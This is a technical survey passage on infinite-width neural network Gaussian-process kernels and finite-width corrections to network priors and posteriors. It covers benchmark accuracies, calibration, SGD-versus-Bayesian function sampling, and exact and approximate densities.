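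The kernels above were also at a disadvantage because networks usually train on many altered copies of each image, such as mirrored or cropped versions, which is hard for a method whose computation grows with the cube of P. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, removed much of this obstacle. They computed the kernel in blocks on many machines and solved the equations with conjugate gradients, an iterative method that only multiplies K by vectors and so avoids factorising it. Their largest kernel covered 5 million images and took up about 100 terabytes.

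Computing the kernel was the most computationally demanding step. For the original CIFAR-10, a squared exponential kernel takes less than one minute to compute on one GPU. The kernel of the Myrtle network, a convolutional network with repeated local pooling, takes about 300 hours, but it reduces the test error from about 40 to about 10 percent.

The table compares percent accuracies on the CIFAR-10 test set. The 2020 kernels used less augmentation than the 2023 kernels, which used 20 altered copies of each training image. The last column gives the accuracy of the best finite network of the same type, trained with augmentation, that Adlam and colleagues list.

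| Architecture | Kernel, 2020 | Kernel, 2023 | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 62.4 | 64.1 | 69.4 |
| Convolutional, no pooling | 73.2 | 81.3 | 85.6 |
| Convolutional, global pooling | 84.8 | – | 86.7 |
| Myrtle | 89.8 | 91.2 | 96.0 |

With augmentation and good training settings, the networks are more accurate than the Gaussian processes in every row, even the fully connected one, where the Gaussian process had been ahead in 2018. The 91.2 percent was the highest accuracy published for a pure kernel method at the time, but its 8.8 percent error is more than twice the trained Myrtle network's 4.0 percent. The gap widens on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set of similar images, where the kernel scored 79.4 percent and the network 89.8 percent.

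On some other data, the kernel is about as accurate as the networks. Adlam and colleagues also trained on CIFAR-5m, a set of images generated by a model trained on CIFAR-10. With 1.6 million of these images, the Myrtle kernel reached 89.5 percent accuracy on held-out ones, and ResNet-18, a standard residual network, reached 89.4. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the kernel reached 44.7 percent without augmentation. Published results without augmentation were 43.1 percent for ResNet-18 and 45.4 for another network.

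For all three kernels tested, the test loss fell as a power of the number of examples over four to five orders of magnitude, and it fell faster for the more complex kernels. These kernels therefore show the same sort of scaling law as networks, even though they learn no features. Full ImageNet would still take a great deal of computation at the usual resolution of 224 × 224 pixels, because a pooled kernel compares every pair of pixels, so each pair of images takes 2,401 times as long as on CIFAR-10.

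Outside images, the results are mixed but more encouraging. On a benchmark for predicting how well mutated virus proteins work, the kernel beat the best published method on three of the six data splits and lost on the other three. For molecules, a kernel based on a graph network had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two simple finite graph networks and 0.301 for the best method. Both datasets are of moderate size, 82,000 to 350,000 examples, and neither has a standard architecture that suits it as well as convolution suits photographs.

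### Calibration

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, meaning it is right on 80 percent of the cases in which it is 80 percent confident. In *Exploring the Uncertainty Properties of Neural Networks' Implicit Priors*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2020) tested whether the Gaussian process is better calibrated than a trained network with the same architecture. They passed the outputs of the process through a softmax to get proper class probabilities. The posterior then has no closed form, so they sampled from it numerically. The sampling is slow, and they used it only for kernels without pooling.

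The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy over groups of predictions with similar confidence. On CIFAR-10, it was 0.031 for the convolutional process and 0.283 for the convolutional network. For the fully connected models, it was 0.072 for the process and 0.209 for the network. The process was also about 3 points more accurate in both cases. With heavy artificial fog added to the images, the accuracy of both convolutional models fell to 29 percent, but the calibration error was 0.134 for the process and 0.420 for the network. On photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes, the average confidence was 0.46 for the process and 0.72 for the network.

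The network used the hyperparameters that suited the process, which might have put it at a disadvantage. Tuning the network separately improved its accuracy but left its calibration broadly the same. Since the two models have nearly the same prior, the experiment suggests that much of the network's overconfidence comes from how it is trained. But a single network is a weak baseline, because ensembles are the usual way to reduce overconfidence, and the process was only competitive with them. With classification treated as regression, it did about as well on shifted images as the best methods in an existing benchmark. On eight small regression problems, it had the lowest error on five, counting ties.

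They also placed an infinitely wide layer on top of features from a network already trained on other data. This extended the process to much larger datasets and gave competitive accuracy, with better calibration than a finite top layer. Like the Bayesian last layer method, this approach is not fully Bayesian because its features come from training.

### Does SGD find functions in proportion to their probability?

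SGD and Bayesian inference can reach similar accuracy while choosing different functions. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues, 2021) therefore compared the probabilities of individual functions. The team trained a million fully connected ReLU networks from different random starts to tell odd from even digits, using 10,000 MNIST images. Each network had two hidden layers of 1,024 units, and training stopped when the training error reached zero. Networks that gave the same answers on 100 test images counted as the same function. There are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible sets of answers, all compatible with the training data. The team counted how often each set occurred among the trained networks, then did the same for a million samples from the posterior of the matching Gaussian process.

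The counts from the SGD runs and the posterior samples usually agreed within a factor of ten. The same few tens of functions made up 90 percent of the probability in both samples. The functions that occurred in both accounted for 97.7 percent of the SGD runs and 99.96 percent of the posterior samples. The average test error was 1.88 percent for SGD and 1.61 percent for the Gaussian process. The agreement also held, less tightly in some cases, for convolutional and recurrent networks, other datasets and several variants of SGD. The NTK matched less well, and the functions found with it accounted for only 66 percent of the SGD runs.

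Mingard and colleagues conclude that the prior over functions, not SGD, is the main reason networks with far more weights than examples predict well. Their explanation is heuristic. A function's posterior probability is the volume of weight settings that compute it, weighted by the prior. If these volumes differ by many orders of magnitude, SGD from a random start is likely to end up in one of the largest. An earlier paper with some of the same authors, *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018), found a similar match for small Boolean functions, and some signs that SGD can differ from random sampling.

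The match is less surprising than the figure of 10³⁰ suggests. Mingard and colleagues also found that errors on different test images are roughly independent, so the probability of a function is close to a product of one error rate per image. Most of the 100 images are easy, so the two methods mainly need to agree on how often networks fail on the few hard ones. The comparison is infeasible on larger test sets because the probability of each function shrinks exponentially with the number of images.

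The match was also worse when the data were harder to learn. With 20 percent of the training labels randomised, the test error was 13.4 percent for the trained networks and 5.8 percent for the process. The functions that both methods found still accounted for 99.3 percent of the posterior samples, but only 24.3 percent of the training runs. Mingard and colleagues expected this, since the volumes then differ less and other influences on SGD matter more. Training settings affected the error even on clean labels. With Adam and a different loss function, increasing the batch size from 32 to 512 raised the test error from 1.13 to 2.67 percent. Mingard and colleagues describe such effects as second-order, and claim to explain only why networks generalise at all, not how to make them generalise better.

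Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, tested the claim without a Gaussian process. They drew random weights until a network fit all the training examples, and compared networks found this way with ones trained by SGD. Greater depth hurt both kinds similarly, which suggests that the architecture is responsible. Greater width improved the SGD-trained networks significantly but not the random ones, which suggests that SGD has a separate effect. The theory in this section would predict the result for the random networks, because the posterior of a sufficiently wide network no longer changes with width.

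Random sampling of this kind is feasible only for small training sets. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) compared it with SGD on three architectures and two datasets, and found that the advantage of SGD generally shrinks as the training set grows. Mingard and colleagues had seen the same trend, and the match they measured became much closer between 1,000 and 20,000 examples. *Deep lifts* (2026) gives a possible reason why random weights can generalise. Large volumes of the weight settings that fit the training data behave like the weights of a smaller network. On this evidence, architecture explains much of why networks generalise, at least on simple tasks with plenty of data. Architecture does not explain the remaining gap on CIFAR-10, where the Myrtle network makes less than half as many errors as its own infinite-width kernel.

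## The output distribution at finite width

A finite network's prior is a mixture of Gaussians, so its distance from the Gaussian process depends on how much the kernel K̂ varies between draws of the hidden weights.

### Excess kurtosis at one input

Write K̂ for K̂(x, x) at a single input x. The output is f = √K̂ Z, where Z is a standard Gaussian independent of K̂. Since E[Z²] = 1 and E[Z⁴] = 3,

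E[f²] = E[K̂] and E[f⁴] = 3E[K̂²].

The excess kurtosis E[f⁴]/E[f²]² − 3 is therefore

3 Var(K̂)/E[K̂]².

The excess kurtosis of the output is never negative. For one hidden layer of N linear units, the relative variance of the kernel is 2/N, which gives an excess kurtosis of 6/N. For ReLU units the relative variance is 5/N and the excess kurtosis is 15/N, or 1.5 at N = 10 and 0.015 at N = 1,000. For comparison, the Laplace distribution, which falls off exponentially on both sides of zero, has an excess kurtosis of 3.

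An excess kurtosis of 0.015 is hard to detect by simulation. The sample excess kurtosis of n Gaussian draws has a standard error of about √(24/n), so 0.015 is two standard errors only with roughly 400,000 random networks. With 2,000 networks, the standard error is 0.11.

The outputs can also fail to be jointly Gaussian even when the output at each input is Gaussian. If each hidden unit outputs the sign of its pre-activation, K̂(x, x) is the same in every network, so f(x) is exactly Gaussian at any width. But K̂(x, x′) still varies between networks. For orthogonal inputs, f(x) + f(x′) has an excess kurtosis of 3/N, so the two outputs are not jointly Gaussian.

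### Uncorrelated but dependent outputs

Two outputs f_a and f_b with separate readout weights are uncorrelated but share K̂, so they are dependent unless K̂ is constant. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2021), in *Precise characterization of the prior predictive distribution of deep ReLU networks*, point out that the same holds for the pre-activations in any hidden layer.

At a single input, the joint density of the outputs depends only on the length of the output vector, because every Gaussian in the mixture has the same variance in all directions. By Maxwell's theorem, a distribution with this symmetry has independent coordinates only if it is Gaussian, so the outputs are dependent whenever they are not Gaussian.

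Observing f_a changes the variance of f_b but not its mean. A large f_a makes a large K̂ more probable. If v is the relative variance of K̂ and y is the observed f_a in units of its standard deviation, the expected K̂ changes by a factor of about

1 + (v/2)(y² − 1)

when v is small. With 100 ReLU units, an observation three standard deviations from zero raises the expected variance of f_b by almost a fifth. An observation of exactly zero lowers it by about 2.5 percent.

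### Depth against width

In a deep ReLU network without biases, the fluctuations of the layers multiply. Take σ_w² = 2 and one input. Scaling the incoming pre-activations by a positive factor scales a ReLU layer's activations by the same factor, so each layer multiplies the kernel by a random number that does not depend on the kernel's value:

K̂ᴸ = K⁰ r_1 r_2 ⋯ r_L.

The factors r_l are independent, with mean 1 and variance 5/N_l. The mean of a product of independent variables is the product of their means, so for equal widths

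E[K̂²]/E[K̂]² = (1 + 5/N)^L,

and the excess kurtosis is 3(1 + 5/N)^L − 3. This agrees with the formula of Noci and colleagues, who count the readout as a layer. With N = 100 and L = 20, the ratio is 2.65 and the excess kurtosis about 5, compared with 0.15 for a single layer of the same width. A network with 240 layers of 300 units has an excess kurtosis of about 155.

If N is large, (1 + 5/N)^L is close to exp(5L/N), so the ratio of depth to width determines how far the prior is from Gaussian. If the widths are unequal, L/N becomes the sum of 1/N_l over the hidden layers. Narrow layers contribute most to this sum, and one layer of 50 units adds as much as twenty layers of 1,000. For a fixed total number of units, the sum is smallest when the widths are equal.

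The logarithm of K̂ is a sum of L independent terms, each with a mean of about −5/(2N) and a variance of about 5/N. When L and N are large and L/N = γ, ln K̂ is approximately Gaussian by the central limit theorem, with mean −5γ/2 and variance 5γ. For 20 layers of 100 units, K̂ has mean 1 but a median of only about 0.6, because a few networks with large outputs account for much of the mean. About one network in twenty has a K̂ above 3.

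Noci and colleagues reached the same limit through the moments of the output, and distinguished three cases:

- If depth grows more slowly than width, the output becomes Gaussian.
- If depth grows in proportion to width, the moments converge to those of a Gaussian variable multiplied by an independent log-normal one.
- If depth grows faster than width, the fourth and all higher moments diverge.

In the second case, they could not conclude from the moments alone that the distributions converge. The central limit theorem for ln K̂ establishes this convergence for a single input. In their simulations with width 100 and depths up to 50, the log-normal mixture fitted the outputs closely.

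In these networks, the weight variances only rescale the output, so they do not affect its excess kurtosis, but the rescaling can be large. If every weight after the first layer has variance 1, a ReLU network with three hidden layers of 100 units multiplies the output variance by 50³ = 125,000. Noci and colleagues therefore suggest choosing the output variance first, dividing it among the layers, and then using width and depth to set how heavy the tails are.

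Biases can stop the excess kurtosis from accumulating with depth. If σ_w² = 1.8 and the biases keep the mean kernel constant across layers, only 81 percent of the kernel's variance carries over from each layer to the next. At N = 100, the excess kurtosis then never exceeds about 0.8, however deep the network is. But such a network is in the ordered phase, so its outputs at different inputs become identical at great depth.

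### Exact densities

Noci and colleagues, and independently Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan in *Exact marginal prior distributions of finite Bayesian neural networks*, derived the full density of the output in 2021. Both results cover a single input and linear or ReLU networks without biases.

The simplest case is a single linear hidden unit. The output f = wh is then a product of two independent Gaussians. Suppose both have variance 1. For fixed h, the output is Gaussian with variance h², and averaging over h gives

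p(f) = ∫ (2π|h|)⁻¹ exp(−f²/(2h²) − h²/2) dh = B₀(|f|)/π.

Here B_ν is the modified Bessel function of the second kind, usually written K_ν. The density is infinite at f = 0, because the product is small whenever one factor is small. For large |f| it falls roughly like exp(−|f|), much more slowly than a Gaussian.

With N linear units and output variance σ², the characteristic function is (1 + σ²t²/N)^(−N/2), which tends to the Gaussian exp(−σ²t²/2) as N grows. Inverting it gives

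p(f) = (|f|/2b)^((N−1)/2) B_((N−1)/2)(|f|/b) / (√π b Γ(N/2)), with b = σ/√N,

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to non-integers. For two units this is exactly the Laplace distribution. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan observe that for any even N the output has the same distribution as a sum of N/2 independent Laplace variables.

Deeper linear networks lead to products of more random factors. Just as the Fourier transform turns sums of independent variables into products, the Mellin transform E[u^s], with s a complex number, does so for products of independent variables. Let

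u = f² N_1⋯N_L / (2^(L+1) σ²).

Then u is a product g_0 g_1 ⋯ g_L of independent factors, where g_0 is half the square of a standard Gaussian and g_l is half the sum of N_l such squares. Each has a known transform, E[g_l^s] = Γ(N_l/2 + s)/Γ(N_l/2), with N_0 = 1. The transform of u is the product of these, and inverting it gives the density of the output up to a constant:

p(f) ∝ G(u | 0, (N_1 − 1)/2, …, (N_L − 1)/2),

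G(u | b_0, …, b_L) = (1/2πj) ∫ u^(−s) Γ(b_0 + s) ⋯ Γ(b_L + s) ds.

The integral runs along a line in the complex plane, and j is the imaginary unit. G is a case of the Meijer G-function, a family that includes most of the classical special functions. With no hidden layer, G(u | 0) = e^(−u), which gives the Gaussian density, and with one hidden layer G reduces to the Bessel function. According to *Bayesian neural network unit priors and generalized Weibull-tail property* (2021), Springer and Thompson expressed the density of a product of independent Gaussians this way in 1970. G has no simpler formula for deep networks, but one can evaluate it numerically and get the moments directly from the gamma functions.

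For ReLU networks, one also has to count the active units. At a given input, each unit is active with probability 1/2, and the square of an active unit's pre-activation has the same distribution as in a linear network. If k_l units are active in layer l, the output therefore has the same distribution as the output of a linear network with widths k_1, …, k_L and the same weight variances. The full density is a mixture of these distributions, weighted by binomial probabilities. Three layers of 100 units have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible sets of active units, but only the numbers k_l matter, so the mixture has about a million terms.

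The output is exactly zero if all the units in any one layer are off. With three hidden layers of five units, this happens with probability 1 − (31/32)³, or 9 percent.

Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan checked their densities against 100 million random networks and found perfect agreement. In their plots, the priors of linear networks with a narrow layer between two layers of 100 units resembled those of uniformly narrow networks. With two units in the middle layer, the excess kurtosis is 3.2, compared with 0.18 if all three layers have 100 units.

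The derivations rely on rotational symmetry, which bias terms break. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan also leave open the joint distribution over several inputs. For linear networks, *Bayesian Interpolation with Deep Linear Networks* (2022) expresses the joint posterior at all inputs exactly in terms of Meijer G-functions.

### Scale mixtures and the weight of the tails

The ReLU density is easier to use as a scale mixture. In *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks*, the random variance K̂ is a constant times a product of gamma-distributed variables, one for each hidden layer, with shape parameters k_l/2, where k_l is the number of active units in layer l. One can therefore sample an output of a network with 20 layers of 100 units by drawing 41 random numbers (20 counts of active units, 20 gamma variables and one Gaussian) instead of more than 190,000 weights.

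The tails of the density become heavier with each layer. For L hidden layers of any fixed widths, the probability of an output larger than t falls roughly like exp(−c t^(2/(L+1))). This is because a large output requires a product of L + 1 Gaussian factors to be large, and the most probable way is for each to be of size t^(1/(L+1)). Width affects the constant c but not the exponent of t, which is 1/2 for three hidden layers.

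Noci and colleagues speculate that heavy tails may help explain why finite networks predict better than infinite ones. *Minimaxity and Admissibility of Bayesian Neural Networks* tests the prior in a much simpler problem, estimating p unknown numbers from one noisy measurement of each, with noise variance 1. Using the measurements themselves as the estimates gives an expected total squared error of p, and no method has a smaller worst-case error. When the prior is a finite ReLU network with fixed weight variances, the Bayesian estimate has a larger worst-case error for p ≥ 3, because the prior's tails are still too light and the estimate pulls large measurements too far towards zero. Adding a suitable prior on the output variance lowers the worst-case error to p for p ≥ 5.

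A scale mixture can also be part of the weight prior. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) gives the weights random variances at several levels, including a joint scale for groups of weights, to regularise the network. In the networks above, every weight has a Gaussian prior with fixed variance, and the mixture comes from the architecture.

### The expansion in 1/N

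Exact densities exist only for special networks, but for wide networks an approximation works for any nonlinearity. At one input, expand the mixture around its mean kernel to second order. With f in units of its standard deviation, v the relative variance of K̂ and g the standard Gaussian density, this gives

p(f) ≈ g(f) [1 + (v/8)(f⁴ − 6f² + 3)].

The correction raises the density for |f| below 0.74 and above 2.33, and lowers it in between. For 100 ReLU units, the density at zero rises by 1.9 percent.

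The table compares this approximation with the exact distribution for a layer of ten linear units, where v = 0.2. It gives the probability that the output lies more than a given number of standard deviations from zero.

| Standard deviations | Gaussian | First order in 1/N | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0455 | 0.0509 | 0.0503 |
| 4 | 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 6 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ |

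The correction removes most of the error at two standard deviations, but at six it is too small by a factor of about 60. Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan explain that higher orders do not fix this, because the approximation at every order is a Gaussian multiplied by a polynomial, and its tail always falls faster than the true one.

For several inputs, the mixture gives

E[f₁f₂f₃f₄] = E[K̂₁₂K̂₃₄] + E[K̂₁₃K̂₂₄] + E[K̂₁₄K̂₂₃],

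where the subscripts number the inputs. The part that a Gaussian with the same covariances would not have is the sum of three covariances between entries of K̂, each of order 1/N. The corresponding sixth-order and higher terms are of order 1/N² or smaller. So to first order, the covariances of the entries of K̂ and a small shift in its mean describe the whole departure from the Gaussian process.

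Yaida (2019), in *Non-Gaussian processes and neural networks at finite widths*, derived recursions that compute the kernel's fluctuations and the shift in its mean layer by layer. Each layer adds fluctuations because it has a finite number of units, and it passes on the fluctuations from the layer below, multiplied by the sensitivity of its kernel to the incoming one. The mean shifts because the kernel recursion is usually nonlinear, so the average of its outputs differs from its output at the average kernel. For ReLU units without biases, the recursion at a single input is linear and this shift is zero.

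Yaida tested the recursions on a million random networks for each width, using one MNIST image as input and two hidden layers of n and 2n units. The predicted output distribution matched the samples down to n of about 10 for linear units and 30 for ReLU units. The ReLU network's excess kurtosis is already about 0.8 at n of about 30.

In *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes*, Hanin (2021) credits Yaida with the first systematic method for any depth, width and nonlinearity. *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (Roberts and Yaida, 2021), written in collaboration with Hanin, develops it into a book-length theory that also covers training. Yaida compares the recursion to renormalisation-group flow, which tracks how the description of a physical system changes with scale; here, layers play the role of scales. In *Criticality in Neural Network Function Space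 through Wilsonian Fixed Points*, Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) treat the Gaussian process as a theory of non-interacting particles and the finite-width terms as interactions.

Every layer adds a term of order 1/N, so the expansion is effectively in powers of L/N, as *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?* (2021) emphasises. For ReLU networks, the first-order estimate of the excess kurtosis is 15L/N. This is accurate for three layers of 1,000 units, but for 20 layers of 100 units it gives 3, while the exact value is about 5.

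### Predictions from the corrected prior

The finite-width prior also changes the posterior. We can compute the effect exactly for a linear network with one hidden layer, because its prior is a mixture of Gaussians with covariance qK, where q has mean 1 and variance 2/N. Suppose two inputs have prior variance 1 and covariance 0.6, and we observe f(x₁) = y without noise. For any q, the predicted mean at x₂ is 0.6y, the same as for the Gaussian process, because q cancels. The variance is 0.64q, and observing y changes the distribution of q, so it also changes the expected variance.

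With y = 3, the variance at x₂ rises from 0.64 to 0.69 at N = 100 and to 0.99 at N = 10. With y = 0, it falls to 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.58 at N = 10. A surprising label thus makes a finite network less certain about other inputs, whereas the variance of a Gaussian process does not depend on the labels. Lu (2023), in *Bayesian inference with finitely wide neural networks*, found the same kind of dependence to first order in 1/N for a layer of cosine units, with a correction proportional to y² − 1. He regards the lack of this dependence in the Gaussian process as a shortcoming for modelling.

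With label noise, finite width also changes the predicted mean. The Gaussian process shrinks its predictions towards zero by an amount that depends on the ratio of noise to kernel. A label far from zero makes a larger kernel more probable, so the finite network shrinks its predictions less.

For nonlinear networks the mean can shift even without noise. Yaida computed the first-order correction for a network with one hidden layer of quadratic units and used it to classify MNIST digits. With few training images, accuracy was highest at a finite width, which he interprets as a regularising effect. With more data, finite width no longer helped. These results come from the first-order formula, not from actual finite networks, and Yaida called for larger experiments.

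The size of these corrections depends on the number of labels as well as on the width. With P noise-free labels, the expected q in the linear network is, to first order,

1 + (**y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** − P)/N.

If the labels look like a draw from the prior, **y**ᵀK⁻¹**y** is close to P and the correction is small. If the squared size of the decorrelated labels averages twice what the prior predicts, the correction is P/N, which is 1 percent for 10 labels and 1,000 units. When there are as many labels as units, this correction is as large as the leading term and the expansion no longer applies.

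## The posterior kernel when training examples are as many as hidden units

The Gaussian process predicts with the same kernel whatever the labels are. This approximation is accurate when a network has many more hidden units than training examples, but practical networks are often trained on more examples than they have units in a layer. The labels then change the kernel, and in the simplest case a quadratic equation gives the size of the change.

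### Why the labels drop out when P is fixed

By Bayes' rule, the posterior density of the empirical kernel K̂ at the training inputs is proportional to its prior density times the probability of the labels **y** given that kernel. In a wide layer the prior density is about exp(−Nγ(K̂)), where the rate function γ measures how improbable a kernel is per hidden unit. With label noise of variance κ, the logarithm of the label probability is, up to a constant,

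−½ **y**ᵀ(K̂ + κI)⁻¹**y** − ½ ln det(K̂ + κI).

Both terms are sums over the P eigenvectors of K̂, so the expression is of order P. If P stays fixed while N grows, the prior's exponent dominates, as it did in the integral over kernels, and the posterior concentrates on the limiting kernel K. Helias and colleagues call the inner part of the network "stiff" in this limit.

In the proportional limit, P and N go to infinity with α = P/N fixed. Both exponents then grow at the same rate, and the most probable kernel balances them. In *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Linear Neural Networks*, Li and Sompolinsky (2020) solved this limit for linear networks of any depth.

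### The equation for one linear hidden layer

Take a linear network with one hidden layer, unit prior variances (σ_v² = σ_w² = 1), no biases and no label noise. Its input kernel is C = XXᵀ/d, where X is the P × d matrix of training inputs. Suppose C is invertible, which requires P ≤ d.

As derived earlier, the prior over the outputs of such a network is a mixture of Gaussians with covariance qC. The random number q has mean 1 and a density proportional to q^(N/2−1) exp(−Nq/2). Observing the labels multiplies this density by N(**y**; 0, qC), which is proportional to q^(−P/2) exp(−**y**ᵀC⁻¹**y**/(2q)). With

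ρ = **y**ᵀC⁻¹**y**/P,

the posterior density of q is proportional to

q^((N−P)/2−1) exp(−Nq/2 − Pρ/(2q)).

This is exact for every N and P. Here ρ is the average squared size of the labels after removing the correlations that C predicts, so it is close to 1 when the labels look like a typical draw from the Gaussian process.

For large N and P, the logarithm of the density is approximately

−(N/2) [q − (1 − α) ln q + αρ/q].

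Setting its derivative to zero gives 1 − (1 − α)/Q − αρ/Q² = 0 at the peak Q, or

Q² − (1 − α)Q − αρ = 0.

The posterior narrows around the positive solution as N and P grow, so the posterior kernel is QC.

When α tends to zero, the equation becomes Q² = Q, and the solution Q = 1 recovers the NNGP. If ρ = 1, then Q = 1 at every α, because the labels are as large as the prior predicts. Labels twice as large have ρ = 4, which gives Q ≈ 1.23 at α = 0.1 and Q = 2 at α = 1. As α grows further, Q approaches ρ. The first-order expansion in 1/N gives 1 + α(ρ − 1), which is 1.3 at α = 0.1 but 4 at α = 1, twice the correct value.

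For N = 100 and ρ = 4, doubling the kernel lowers the prior density by a factor of about e¹⁵. With 100 labels, it raises the probability of the labels by a factor of e⁶⁵, so the doubled kernel is far more probable under the posterior than the original one. With 5 labels, the gain is only e³·³, which is too small to offset the lower prior density. At 100 labels, the posterior therefore concentrates around a kernel that almost never occurs in the prior. Baglioni and colleagues conclude that an approximation of the prior has to be accurate in its tails as well as near its peak.

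### The length of the readout vector

The factor q also has the same distribution as |w|², the squared length of the readout vector, as we saw by integrating out the input weights first. This remains true after conditioning on the labels, so Q is the most probable squared length of the trained readout vector. Helias and colleagues use this interpretation in their derivation.

For α < 1, one can see where this length comes from by rewriting the equation as

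Q = (1 − α) + αρ/Q.

Given the hidden features, the labels fix P of the N directions of the readout vector. The other N − P directions each keep their prior variance of 1/N, so together they contribute 1 − α to Q. The term αρ/Q is the squared length of the shortest readout vector that reproduces the labels from the trained features. At α = 1 no free directions remain, so Q equals this term.

When α exceeds 1, the readout weights alone cannot fit arbitrary labels, because there are more equations (P) than weights (N). Li and Sompolinsky call such networks narrow and note that they can reach zero training error only by changing their hidden weights. The equation for Q still holds.

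### What the scale factor does to predictions

Without label noise, Q cancels from the predicted mean, as q did in the earlier example with two inputs. The predictive variance is Q times that of the Gaussian process. With ρ = 4 and α = 1, the finite network has the same predicted mean as the infinite one, but its predictive standard deviation is 41 percent larger.

The expected squared error of a network drawn from the posterior is the squared error of the mean plus the variance. Finite width therefore increases this error when the labels are larger than the prior predicts (ρ > 1) and reduces it when they are smaller.

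With label noise, the mean also depends on Q. It equals the prediction of the original Gaussian process with noise variance κ/Q in place of κ. The equation for Q becomes

1 − Q = (1/N) [tr(QC(QC + κI)⁻¹) − **y**ᵀ(QC + κI)⁻¹QC(QC + κI)⁻¹**y**].

The trace is approximately the number of eigenvalues of QC well above κ. Only directions that the data determine despite the noise can change the kernel, and there may be far fewer of them than examples. For instance, a linear network with 10 input coordinates has at most 10 such directions, even with 1,000 training examples.

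### Deep linear networks, one layer at a time

Li and Sompolinsky start at the output and integrate out one layer of weights after another. After integrating out the readout weights, the hidden weights have their prior density multiplied by exp(−E), with

E = ½ **y**ᵀK̂_L⁻¹**y** + ½ ln det K̂_L,

where K̂_L is the empirical kernel of the last hidden layer. Next they integrate out the weights between the last two hidden layers. In the proportional limit this gives the same expression with uK̂_{L−1} in place of K̂_L, where the number u satisfies an equation like the one for Q, plus terms that depend only on u. The procedure therefore repeats down to the input. Every layer contributes the same factor u, which solves

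1 − u = α(1 − ρ/u^L),

and the posterior kernel is u^L C. For one hidden layer this is the equation for Q again.

The table shows the total scale u^L for labels with ρ = 4.

| α | 1 hidden layer | 3 hidden layers | 10 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.23 | 1.55 | 2.20 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.83 | 3.53 |

Depth makes the kernel easier to rescale, because each layer only has to change a little. For any positive α, the scale tends to ρ at infinite depth, where ρ is the scale that makes the labels most probable. Helias and colleagues cite a rigorous result of this kind, in which an infinitely deep linear network with a fixed prior has the same posterior as a shallow one with a prior chosen to maximise the probability of the labels.

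Li and Sompolinsky state that their solution is exact when N, P and the input dimension go to infinity together. Later work derived exact formulas for linear networks of finite size, and Baglioni and colleagues say these formulas give the layer-by-layer method a rigorous basis. The scaled kernel is therefore an established result for linear networks.

### Nonlinear hidden units

In 2023, Pacelli and colleagues extended the result to networks with one nonlinear hidden layer by replacing the input kernel C with the limiting kernel K, so that the posterior kernel is QK. This might work because, for fixed readout weights, the output vector **f** = Σ_i w_i **a**_i is a sum of N independent random vectors, where **a**_i lists the activations of unit i. If this sum is Gaussian with covariance |w|²K, the rest of the linear calculation carries over.

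For a fixed number of inputs, the central limit theorem makes the sum Gaussian. When P grows in proportion to N, the sum is a vector whose number of coordinates grows in proportion to its number of terms, and the ordinary theorem no longer applies. The approximation is wrong for some quantities. For example, the kernel of a ReLU layer at a single input has a relative variance of 5/N, but the linear formula gives 2/N.

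However, the kernel enters the calculation only through **t**ᵀK̂**t**, and the important vectors **t** are spread over many inputs. Each hidden unit then contributes the square of a sum of many activations. If that sum is nearly Gaussian, its square has a relative variance of 2, as in a linear network, and averaging over N units reduces this to 2/N. Baglioni and colleagues say that generalised central limit theorems justify this step only informally.

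Baglioni and colleagues extended the idea to deep networks in 2026 with what they call the equivalent Wishart ansatz. An ansatz is an assumed form for a solution. They assume that the randomness of each hidden layer, passed on through the kernel recursion, makes the last kernel fluctuate as if it followed a Wishart distribution, the exact distribution in linear networks. The posterior kernel is then q₁q₂⋯q_L K, where K is the limiting kernel of the deep network. One finds the L numbers q_l by minimising

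Σ_l (q_l − ln q_l) + (1/N) [ln det(K_q + κI) + **y**ᵀ(K_q + κI)⁻¹**y**],

where K_q = q₁q₂⋯q_L K. For ReLU networks this gives the same theory that Li and Sompolinsky had proposed as a heuristic. The minimisation is rigorous once one grants the ansatz (and some regularity of the data), but the ansatz itself is exact only for linear networks.

ReLU units need an additional argument, because their activations have a positive mean, whereas a Wishart matrix is built from variables with mean zero. Baglioni and colleagues argue that the mean produces one very large eigenvalue in K. This eigenvalue suppresses the vectors **t** that point along the mean, so the error disappears for large P.

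They also measured how often random networks produce atypical kernels, using a sampling method that favours rare cases. For error function networks with three and five hidden layers, the rate function was close to the prediction, although very large kernels were slightly rarer than predicted. ReLU networks deviated more, and their atypical kernels were more common than predicted. A Gaussian approximation of the fluctuations was much less accurate for both types of network.

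### Sampling networks with Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics can sample finite networks from the posterior and so test these predictions. It is gradient descent with noise added at every step. If θ contains all the weights, each with prior variance 1 (the factors 1/√N then multiply the weights inside the network), the update is

θ ← θ − η∇[½|**y** − **f**|² + ½κ|θ|²] + √(2ηκ) ξ,

where η is the step size and ξ is a vector of fresh standard Gaussian noise. The term ½κ|θ|² is weight decay and represents the prior. After many steps, the distribution of θ settles on the posterior, apart from an error proportional to η.

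One discards the early steps and averages the outputs over the later ones. Networks from nearby steps are almost identical, so this requires long runs. Baglioni and colleagues generated about ten million samples for each data point, with η = 0.001. They also used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which moves through the weights with momentum and has no step-size error.

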